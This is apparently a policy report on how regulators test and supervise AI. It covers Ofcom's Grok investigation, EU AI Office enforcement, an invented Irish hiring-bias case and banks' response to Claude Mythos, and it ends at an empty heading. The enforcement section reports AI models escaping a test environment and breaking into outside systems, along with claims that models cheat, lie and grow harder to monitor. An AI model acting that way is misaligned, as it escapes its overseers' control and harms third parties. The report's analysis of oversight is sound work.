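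AISI has a technical staff of similar size, but all of it works on AI, while Ofcom's experts also cover broadcasting, phone networks, radio spectrum and post. Ofcom's AI strategy describes an Online Safety Technology Lab, where staff can test tools such as content filters. In one experiment they measured how far someone could remove common watermarks, the hidden marks that identify an image as AI-made. Ofcom wrote that its research on deepfakes directly informed its draft code on fraudulent advertising, whereas AISI's results have no such direct path into a regulator's rules.

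The law also gives Ofcom access to companies' systems, while AISI can get such access only if the companies agree. Ofcom's *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025) explains how it expects to use each power.

| Power | What Ofcom can get | Who does the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Records, figures or the results of a test Ofcom specifies | The company |
| Remote viewing | A live view of a system or test, usually by screen sharing | The company's staff, while Ofcom watches |
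| Skilled person's report | An outside expert's report on a possible failure | The expert, with the company's help |
| Interview | Answers from people connected with the service | Nobody has to run a test |
| Audit or inspection | Documents, and a view of systems on equipment at British premises | The company and Ofcom's inspectors |

Suppose Ofcom wants to know how well a platform's filter catches a certain kind of illegal image. It can send the company 10,000 test images in a protected file and specify how to run the test. The company then reports that the filter caught 9,200. After the company repairs the filter, Ofcom can order a second test to see whether it works better.

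However, Ofcom expects to receive most results as totals or averages. A total would show the 800 missed images but not whether the filter had failed mainly on, say, photographs of people with darker skin. Ofcom would have to think to ask for that breakdown. It also cannot operate the service itself, because under the guidance the company's employees run every test. An AISI tester who sees something odd can immediately try another prompt, whereas an Ofcom official watching a shared screen has to ask a company employee to do it.

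Ofcom can also send an information notice to anyone who appears to hold information it needs for its online safety work. This could include an AI company that supplies a model to a social network, even if Ofcom does not regulate the company. Remote viewing, however, covers only regulated services and some businesses that support them, such as payment or hosting companies. *OFCOM's powers and duties in relation to regulated services*, the relevant part of the Act, requires every notice to be proportionate to Ofcom's purpose.

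Companies have tested that limit in court. In February 2026 Ofcom asked Meta, TikTok and X for detailed figures on the posts they had removed and how many people had seen harmful content. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety* (2026) reports that X called the request the most burdensome it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. The High Court rejected the companies' challenge on 30 October. The ruling strengthened Ofcom's powers but came eight months after the requests.

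### What Ofcom could learn about Grok

Ofcom used both its researchers and its legal powers to investigate X over Grok, a chatbot made by the AI company xAI. Users could publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter photographs of other people. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that Grok was producing sexual images of real people, including children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, opened a formal investigation on 12 January and sent legally binding requests for information the following week.

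Ofcom's investigation concerns X's duties as a social network. Ofcom first examined whether X had properly assessed the risks of illegal content and of harm to children, and whether it had done enough to protect users (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, updated several times since) describes research in which Ofcom used accounts it managed to observe X and the chatbot Grok directly in February and March 2026. Such tests can show what the chatbot will do for an ordinary user on a particular day. But by early February X had said it had introduced measures against the images, so the researchers were probably testing a different system from the one that had produced them.

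A few hundred refusals would not rule out rare failures, and at a million requests a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still produce 1,000 images daily. The law also limits what testers can try. On 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create, or ask for, an intimate image of someone without their consent, so a tester without a legal exemption could not lawfully repeat the requests users had made in January.

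Ofcom could answer the other questions only from X's records, which could show whether X had considered the risk before it introduced the feature, how many images it removed and how long that took. If a risk assessment omitted altered photographs, Ofcom could use that as evidence of a breach without knowing how Grok works. It would need xAI's help to find out why the model generated the images, but X's duties do not depend on the reason.

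The investigation has led to one fix so far. Ofcom found that, in some circumstances, accounts with no proof of age could still see pornography that X's age checks were meant to block. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X changed its system immediately, and on 14 October Ofcom set aside the child-protection part of the case without a finding. Digital Policy Alert records that the remaining investigation covers illegal content, complaints and reporting. At that date the case had been open for nine months, and Ofcom had issued no provisional decision against X. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

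Ofcom has less power over the standalone Grok app. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that the Act generally does not cover images that a chatbot creates for one person without searching the internet, unless the images are pornographic or the person can share them with the chatbot's other users. If they are pornographic, the service must check users' ages. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the app for creating illegal images, even though the same company made the chatbot on X. The Information Commissioner's Office could go further in one respect, because data protection law also applies to how companies develop a model. It opened its own investigation of X and xAI in February. Ofcom has been preparing for new powers over AI services, which the government plans to introduce through secondary legislation.

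Since then Ofcom has begun testing chatbots more systematically. Its *Transparency notice* (2026), published in June, announces research on services including ChatGPT, Grok, Snapchat's My AI and Talkie. Researchers pose as adults and as children aged 13 to 17, follow a set protocol and record how each chatbot responds. Ofcom expected to finish by the end of 2026. It also planned to query several models through their APIs to see whether they would produce content harmful to children.

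Ofcom can therefore test general-purpose models by questioning them and judging the replies. This works well for checking whether a chatbot discusses self-harm with a 13-year-old. Ofcom's research does not cover the dangerous abilities that AISI tests for.

### Germany's network agency

Germany's telecoms regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency), also regulates electricity, gas, post and railways. In February 2026 the German cabinet approved a bill to apply the EU AI Act. The bill would make the agency the main authority for AI systems on the market and the central contact for companies and the European Commission. Regulators that already check products such as medical devices would keep that work, and the financial supervisor BaFin would cover AI in the financial activities it oversees.

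The bill also places a coordination and competence centre inside the agency. Regulators could ask the centre for help with difficult technical questions, so they would not each need a full team of AI specialists. The bill creates an independent chamber within the agency for especially sensitive uses, such as AI in policing and migration.

The Bundesnetzagentur employs about 3,000 people, most of whom work on its older duties. It has long tested whether radio equipment on sale in Germany meets the rules, and it has its own measurement laboratory. In 2017 it banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll whose microphone and wireless connection could pass on a child's conversations unnoticed. German law prohibits transmitters disguised as everyday objects, so the agency only had to show what the doll contained and how it connected. It did not have to assess the quality of the speech software.

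A new doll with a language model inside would be harder to assess. The agency could still examine the microphone and wireless connection in the same way, but laboratory measurements could not show whether the doll would ever encourage a child to do something dangerous. Testing for that would require long and varied conversations with the doll.

So far the agency has mainly given advice and prepared for supervision. In July 2025 it opened a help desk to explain the AI Act to companies, especially smaller ones. It has also worked on regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can develop an AI system under a regulator's guidance. The AI Act puts the AI Office in charge of the rules on general-purpose models, so the German agency, which mainly coordinates and assesses AI applications, has little legal reason to build a laboratory like AISI's. Its competence centre's ability to help a hospital regulator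 with a malfunctioning model will depend on whom it hires, and German public-sector pay will make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

### Singapore's IMDA

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media and promotes the country's digital industry, does more testing despite having less legal power over AI. Singapore has relied mostly on voluntary frameworks and has no general AI law like the EU's, so IMDA has had to persuade companies to test their systems.

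Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, began by giving companies tools to test their own AI systems. AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing framework with software that can check, for example, whether a system that makes predictions treats different groups fairly. It was not designed for language models, so in 2024 IMDA and its partners released Project Moonshot, a free program that runs sets of test questions and attacks against models and the applications built on them. A bank could use it to test a complaints system without sending any customer's letter to the regulator.

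In 2025 IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, which it set up to develop testing tools, ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. The participants found that general benchmarks were often a poor guide to a particular application, and that suitable test data rarely existed at the start. Testers had to work out which mistakes mattered in each case. They also learned to check an application's intermediate steps, because checking only the final answer can miss where an error began.

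This resembles the FCC's use of private laboratories, but without a fixed standard or a compulsory certificate. IMDA turned some of the lessons into a starter kit for testing applications built on language models for risks such as invented answers, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks through prompts. The kit can make tests more consistent, but a company that does badly on them may have no legal duty to tell IMDA.

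IMDA has also organised tests of general-purpose models themselves. In late 2024 it invited people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four language models, in English and in their own languages. A tester from Indonesia or Vietnam can recognise a local stereotype that a British or American laboratory would probably miss. This is a good reason for several countries to test the same model even when one of them has far more money.

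Singapore uses a university for deeper technical work. In 2024 the government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which IMDA helps to fund, as the country's AI safety institute. Singapore then led a joint exercise in which it and other countries' institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Swahili. They examined how well the models' safeguards worked in each language, which matters because a model may refuse a harmful request in English but comply with it in another language.

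IMDA can therefore help to test general-purpose models as well as the applications built on them. Its published tests have concentrated on bias, safeguards and reliability, and it has published much less on whether a model can carry out a major cyber attack or help to make a weapon. Like AISI, it would depend on the developer's goodwill to test an unreleased closed model, and Singapore is a much smaller market than Britain.

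## The European split between the AI Office and national authorities

Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office in Brussels supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products built on them. This resembles the British division between AISI and the sector regulators, except that the AI Office can demand access to a model and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. A national authority that traces a fault to a model can therefore ask the AI Office for help, though the help it can get depends on who made the product and the kind of fault.

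### Who supervises what

The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from an AI system, which is a finished product that may contain such a model. The provider of a system puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses it at work. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is the provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows the current division of supervision. Only the Commission can enforce the duties of model providers, and it must entrust this work to the AI Office. All model providers must document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Providers of the most powerful models, called "models with systemic risk" in the Act, must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.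 A bank's national financial supervisor normally oversees its high-risk AI systems.

In the summer of 2026, the EU changed who supervises AI products when the same company supplies both the model and the product. The original Act gave the AI Office powers over these products but did not make it the only supervisor. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the office "exclusively competent" for them and for products whose model comes from another company in the same corporate group.

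Parliament and the Council adopted this change on 8 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records its publication on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, and the office's exclusive powers have applied since 2 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

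| Who makes the product | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises an employer that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A company unconnected to the model's developer | National authority | National authority |
| The model's developer, or a company in the same group | AI Office, with exceptions | National authority, unless the employer belongs to that group |
| Any company, if the product is part of a very large online platform or search engine | AI Office | National authority, unless the employer is also the provider or belongs to its group |

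In every row, the AI Office supervises the general-purpose model. The exceptions in the second row leave some products with national authorities even when one company made both the model and the product. These exceptions cover products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, and systems for critical infrastructure or the courts. Systems that banks, police forces and border authorities provide themselves can also stay with national authorities.

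Two hiring tools that do the same thing can therefore have different supervisors, depending on who owns the companies that made them. When the model's developer also made the tool, the AI Office can examine the two together, which makes it easier to find where a fault began. But its staff may know little about how employers in a particular country recruit. The employer still answers to the national authority, so a single unfair rejection could involve both that authority and the AI Office.

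### An invented case in Ireland

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. The Omnibus postponed the strict requirements for such software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tools already on sale by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside a tool would count as a significant change, which could matter a great deal for products whose models change every few months. The following case is therefore set in the spring of 2028 and concerns a new tool.

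Ireland has spread its work under the Act among 15 bodies, from the Central Bank and the Data Protection Commission to the Marine Survey Office. The government's General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill, an outline of the planned law from February 2026, would add an AI Office of Ireland, separate from the AI Office in Brussels. It would coordinate the 15 bodies, give them access to shared technical expertise and act as Ireland's single point of contact. Germany's bill concentrates far more of the work in its network agency. The Irish plan leaves each product to regulators who know its field, but few of the 15 bodies are likely to have enough work to justify their own team of model testers.

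A hiring tool would most naturally fall to the Workplace Relations Commission, which handles complaints about discrimination at work. In this case, the tool comes from a small Irish company that pays an American developer for access to its model. After several complaints, the authority prepares 1,000 pairs of CVs, identical except that one CV in each pair mentions a year of maternity leave. The tool ranks the applicant who took leave lower in 620 pairs.

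If the leave made no difference, she would come lower in about 500 pairs, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 16. The result is more than seven standard deviations away, so chance cannot plausibly explain it.

The authority then runs the same CVs through the tool with a different model, and the applicant who took leave ranks lower in 508 pairs. When the authority gives the CVs to the original model without the tool's instructions, she ranks lower in 605 pairs. The fault is almost certainly in the original model. The tests need no special access, and an authority with a competent data analyst could run them.

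They do not show whether the developer knew about the fault, whether an update introduced it or whether an earlier version is free of it. Under the Act the authority can get the toolmaker's documents and data, and in some circumstances its source code, but the toolmaker has never seen the developer's internal tests.

### How the authority asks for help

The authority must first make "all appropriate efforts" to get the missing information itself. If it cannot finish its investigation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office must then supply, without delay and within 30 days, the information it considers relevant to whether the hiring tool breaks the law.

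Thirty days is short if the office has to get the information from the developer. If it gives the developer three weeks to reply, it has nine days left to read the answer and pass on the relevant parts. The office also decides what is relevant, and the Irish authority would find it hard to challenge that choice because it has never seen the documents. A precise request, such as "all test results comparing applicants with and without career breaks, for versions released since January", would leave less room for a narrow answer than a request for "information about bias".

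The authority can also ask the Commission to use its powers over the model, for example to test it. The request must be necessary and proportionate to the authority's own work, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer.

If the American developer also made the hiring tool, the Irish authority cannot investigate the developer itself. Instead, it sends its evidence through Ireland's single point of contact and asks the AI Office to assess the case. The office must take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, saying that it will act or explaining why it will not. During that time, an employer could use the tool to reject thousands of people, although the authority could still take action against the employer.

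A toolmaker that builds on a general-purpose model can itself complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. It may understand the model better than the national authority does, but it also depends on the provider for its product and may not want to start a dispute.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission can require the developer to hand over the documentation the Act obliges it to keep, and any further information needed to check its compliance. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for ignoring the request or giving a misleading answer.

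The AI Office may evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance when the documents are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks across the EU from the most powerful models. It must first consult the AI Board, on which every member state has a seat.

The maternity-leave fault does not clearly fit either reason for a test by the AI Office. A developer that documented its model properly and warned toolmakers about this bias might have complied with its duties even though the bias remained. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes large-scale harm to fundamental rights, which could cover a model that puts mothers at a disadvantage in hiring tools across Europe. But the code of practice for these models concentrates on weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Irish authority has a much stronger claim to the developer's documents than to a test by the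 AI Office.

If the office decides to test a model, it can request more access than most outside testers have ever had. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, lists the model's weights, its source code and the computers it runs on. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can use. METR's team at Anthropic has roughly that level of access, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

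The Commission can also order a provider to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. This stops the provider from learning the questions and training the model to answer them, but it also removes a safeguard. AISI discovered its July incident because its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine, so the Commission would need good monitoring of its own before it ordered a provider to switch off logging.

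The office has some powers over products that it lacks over models. When it supervises a developer's own hiring tool, it can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The Act's section on models provides for document requests, access to models and fines, but not for inspections. The inspection power may make little difference for a developer whose engineers and computers are in California.

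### What the authority gets back

The Irish authority would probably receive documents or extracts, which it would have to keep confidential. The documents might show, for example, that the bias appeared with an update in January and that the previous version did not have it. The authority could use this to make the toolmaker return to the older version for as long as the developer offers it.

The Irish authority does not have to wait for the AI Office before it protects applicants. Its own tests show that the tool treats women who have taken maternity leave worse, and that is enough evidence to act on even if the authority cannot explain the model's behaviour. The company that made the tool is responsible for it wherever the fault began. The authority can require the company to correct the tool, and can restrict the tool or take it off the Irish market if the company fails to do so.

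The provider and the Commission decide whether to change a model. The Commission can require the provider to meet its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires both an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, so the Commission might not be able to use this power against a dangerous model whose provider seems to have followed every rule.

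The 30-day procedure sends information only to the authority that asked. If a Spanish company has built another hiring tool on the same model, the Spanish authority may have to learn of the problem from the Irish one. The Act gives them ways to do this, including joint investigations that the AI Office can help coordinate, but using them depends on someone knowing that both tools use the same model.

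### The scientific panel and testing facilities

A scientific panel of independent experts supports the AI Office and can also help national authorities. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* limits the panel to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. Each EU country should have one to three members on the panel, if suitable people apply.

The panel can issue a qualified alert to warn the office that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 members if the panel is full. It gives the office a reason to test the model but does not require it to. A member working on a task can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a developer if a third of the panel supports the request.

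Panel members cannot work for an AI provider during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. This protects the panel's credibility, but it may exclude some of the best testers, because many learned their work as employees or contractors of AI companies.

The Irish authority could ask the panel to check its experiment with the CVs. Ireland might have to pay for the advice, at the same rate as the Commission. For a country with 15 authorities, this could be a cheap source of occasional help, but it could not replace permanent staff, because the Commission pays members only for particular tasks that the AI Office has requested and the panel, unlike a laboratory, cannot start work the next day.

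The Act also requires the Commission to designate at least one "Union AI testing support structure", a facility that tests products and gives technical advice when authorities ask. The article that creates these facilities sets no date or minimum size. Such a facility could repeat the Irish experiment on ten hiring tools, or design a test that every national authority could use, but it would not automatically have access to a closed model's internals.

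### Staff and money

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in late July, days before the new powers took effect. AISI, which has no regulatory duties, has more than 100 technical staff. In 2025 the Commission put the AI Office's total staff at more than 125, but that figure included lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrators.

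The office can buy some of the capacity it lacks. In 2025 the Commission sought bids for about €9 million of outside work on risks such as biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control. It can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf, but must first consider any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. As with the panel, this may rule out some of the firms with the most experience.

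The Omnibus gave the AI Office more products to supervise without guaranteeing it more staff. Lawmakers wrote that the office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise, and added a duty to give it adequate resources. But that duty is "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the money still depends on the EU's ordinary budget negotiations. The office can recover its costs from a company whose product breaks the rules, but only after it has done the work.

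National authorities also started late. Every country was supposed to name its authorities and publish their contact details by August 2025. When lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, they cited the delay in setting up these authorities as one reason. The Act requires each country to give its authorities enough permanent staff with an in-depth understanding of AI, and to report on their resources every two years. The first reports were due in August 2025, before some countries had an authority to report on.

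### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes them from the companies' side in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the office very cooperative until then, but the requests showed that it now expected providers to have worked out which rules applied to them and to have the necessary documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

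More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), an article on the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, while others concerned copyright and training data and went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office. If the 36 people in the evaluation unit had to read all the answers, each would handle about one company, which would leave little time for testing.

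The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. The whistleblower channel may be especially useful, since a developer's employees know which documents the office should request.

Two incidents soon tested these powers. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during cyber tests. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases.

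In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed that the office had asked about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered insufficient. That finding is a step towards an evaluation, because the Act allows the office to test a model for compliance when the information it has gathered by formal request is insufficient.

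*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model or system goes on the market. A company could argue that an accident in its laboratory is therefore exempt. The Commission could reply that the same model, or a closely related one, was already on sale, and that the accident is evidence about the risks of the released product. The Commission's argument is stronger than the company's if the model was already available to customers. It is much weaker if no customer has used the model, although such a model can still break into someone else's computers.

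By November the Commission had sent both companies further questions, which Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. It was still gathering information in late November, three months after the first requests.

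### Is the office moving fast enough?

In an open letter to EU leaders, the research and campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. The signatories also object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including how much computing power a company used and how its models scored in tests.

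The Commission says publicly that enforcement has begun. Regnier called the Act "fully enforced" and no longer just rules on paper, and Virkkunen promised to take all necessary steps to make companies comply. The requests support the claim that enforcement has begun. Three weeks was quick for a first use of new powers, and a regulator that wants its decisions to survive in court has good reason to collect documents before it takes drastic action.

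That answers the complaint about pace better than the complaint about checking. If a developer reports that its model failed to complete a simulated attack, the office can learn from documents how the developer ran the test, but someone has to rerun it to find out whether a higher token limit would have changed the result. The law lets the office demand the weights for that purpose, but 36 people could rerun tests thoroughly for only a few models at a time.

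## Claude Mythos and the reach of financial supervisors in 2026

When the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, no bank supervisor had a clear right to test it, and the AI Office would not gain its powers over models until August. Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Anthropic did not release it to the public but offered it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

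Supervisors needed to know what Claude Mythos could do to a bank's network and how well the banks could withstand it. They could ask the banks about their defences, but they had to learn about the model from Anthropic or from a testing body that Anthropic had given access.

### What AISI measured

In Britain that body was AISI, which had early access to the model, according to City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts these exercises into four levels of difficulty, and no model had solved one at the expert level before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at that level, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

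Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attacker has to combine many, so AISI also used The Last Ones, its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office computers before reaching that system, so AISI learned little about its skill with industrial equipment.

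The model was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so these results probably understate what it could do with more. But AISI had told the model to attack, given it network access and, as in its other ranges at the time, left out defenders. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in. AISI could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

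AISI left open the case of a large bank whose security staff watch its network day and night. Some of the bank's smaller suppliers may have networks much more like the simulated one.

AISI tested a newer version a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because no model had completed that attack before and one success is enough to show that a model can. The rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones is weaker evidence of progress, because two equally capable versions, given ten attempts each, could differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

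### The first weeks in London

By 12 April the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury were holding urgent talks with the NCSC and major banks, according to a Financial Times story relayed by Reuters (2026). They used an existing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. Computing's *UK regulators set sights on Anthropic’s Mythos* lists the group's members, which include the authorities, the trade body UK Finance, eight of the biggest British banks, four financial infrastructure providers and two insurers.

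The industry group met on 22 April and declared UK banks "prepared" for the risk from Claude Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The verdict was surprisingly calm, though banks have an obvious reason not to announce that they are unprepared. Only days earlier, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had suggested that the model might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

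The British banks had also not yet tried the model on their own systems. On 16 April Anthropic's regional head said in an interview that UK financial institutions would get it within a week (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week*, 2026). Six weeks later Bailey said they still did not have it (Reuters, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). The group therefore could not have meant by "prepared" that its British members had used Mythos to find and fix their own weaknesses.

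### The joint statement of 15 May

In their joint statement of 15 May, the Bank, the FCA and the Treasury warned that current frontier models already surpassed skilled practitioners in cyber ability, and worked faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They wanted boards to understand the risk and pay for defences, including replacing systems that their makers no longer support. They also told firms to fix more flaws, faster, keep track of software from suppliers, restrict access within their networks, and prepare to recover quickly from an attack.

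The authorities added that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations. A supervisor could use it to start a conversation with a bank that was slow to repair its software, but would need existing rules to make the bank act.

The statement's account of the threat did not mention Mythos or AISI and cited no test. It also made stronger claims than AISI had published. AISI had measured success against networks without defenders, and in its first round the model failed to finish the attack seven times out of ten. AISI had published its second round of results two days before the statement, though the timing may be a coincidence.

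The best evidence of what the Bank knew is a later letter from Bailey (2026) to the House of Commons Treasury Committee, dated 9 July, which listed the Bank's contacts as the firms it regulates, AI providers, AISI and the NCSC. The firms described their defences and their own use of AI, which the Bank treats as confidential. The NCSC supplied threat intelligence and technical expertise. Bailey mentioned AISI's "guidance and expertise" and cited one of its evaluations, which covered OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rather than Mythos Preview. His figure for Mythos Preview came from Anthropic, which had counted 23,019 possible flaws found by the model in open-source software by 22 May.

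AISI was in touch with the authorities before they issued the statement. According to Bailey's letter, the resilience group brought together firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI in May, then held a webinar on the 14th. The authorities could therefore have heard about AISI's tests directly, but neither the statement nor the letter shows that they based the statement on those tests. They did not need detailed results to write it, because the NCSC had long given banks much the same advice, and that advice applies whether Mythos completed an attack in three attempts out of ten or six.

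The Bank was unusually well connected, but much of what it knew about the models came from the companies that sell them. The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records that Bailey had also talked to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had himself been surprised by how far the model had advanced. When Bailey told MPs that such models learn to cheat and lie, he added that "we get this from the firms who are developing it".

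Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and supervisors from the largest economies. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief the board's members on weaknesses Mythos had identified in the financial system's cyber defences. This was valuable for countries without a body like AISI. But the board cannot compel a company to answer, so Anthropic could decide how much to tell it, and most members could not run their own tests to check the answers.

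### Questions for banks in the euro area

In April, the ECB was also preparing to question banks about their readiness, according to IT Brief UK. It later called euro-area banks together after learning that Mythos had found flaws in financial software widely used in the region, The Next Web reported. By 29 May, it was telling them to repair their technology faster (Pape, 2026, *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock*).

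The ECB was in a weaker position than the Bank of England because the EU had no public tester with early access. If Mythos had found a flaw in a payments program, a European supervisor could ask a bank whether it used that program but could not look for further flaws itself. Finance ministers and the European Commission pressed Anthropic for access. At the end of May, the company offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two then had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

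ENISA does not supervise banks. Anything it learned about banking software would have to pass through another organisation before the ECB could act on it, much as AISI's findings have to reach the FCA.

### American banks get the model first

In Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of Wall Street banks on the day of Anthropic's announcement. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Within a week some of the banks were testing Mythos internally, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

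The American authorities put less in writing than the British or the ECB, and by the end of May had still set no formal expectations for banks. But their largest banks had access to Mythos, which was more useful than a statement. A bank that runs Mythos on its own network learns which machines are vulnerable, and its examiner can ask for the list and check a month later how many flaws remain. Supervisors in London could not yet ask British banks for such a list.

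Canada's bank regulator was more direct than the British authorities and named Mythos in an April email to banks' technology chiefs. The public learned of the email only in July, through an access-to-information request (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*).

### The June licence requirement

On 12 June the US Commerce Department cut off most of the world's access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it did so through a letter to Anthropic, not an industry-wide rule. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use them, even a foreign employee of Anthropic working in the United States. Fable 5 is a more restricted version of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Public reports traced the letter to an American company's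 warning that researchers had found a way round the safeguards.

Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it lifted the controls altogether.

Before the order, Commerce had not treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and it had long held that using software remotely is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The licence requirement, as written, covered allied central banks as well as hostile intelligence services, so even a foreign supervisor that had negotiated its own access to the model would have needed a licence to continue testing.

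After 30 June Fable 5 became widely available again, but at first only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5, according to Techzine. In mid-July large British banks still had no date for access, and the few banks in Britain that could use Mythos were mainly branches of American ones, according to CFi.CN's *英国银行无缘顶级AI安全模型Mythos 政府顾问紧急敲响警钟* (2026). Bocconi University's *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response* reports that Anthropic decided to extend Mythos to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan. These organisations could also face a long wait, since the British banks still lacked access in July after it was announced in April.

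AISI was testing Mythos 5 by 25 July. ENISA got Mythos 5 after months of talks, but only for defensive use and without the newer version 5.1. Defensive use should allow ENISA to look for flaws in European systems, though it is less clear that it would cover a simulated attack like AISI's. Bailey told MPs that a model of this kind is overtaken within two or three months. A public body that negotiates for longer than that will usually be testing a model that newer ones have already overtaken.

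### Why supervisors questioned the banks

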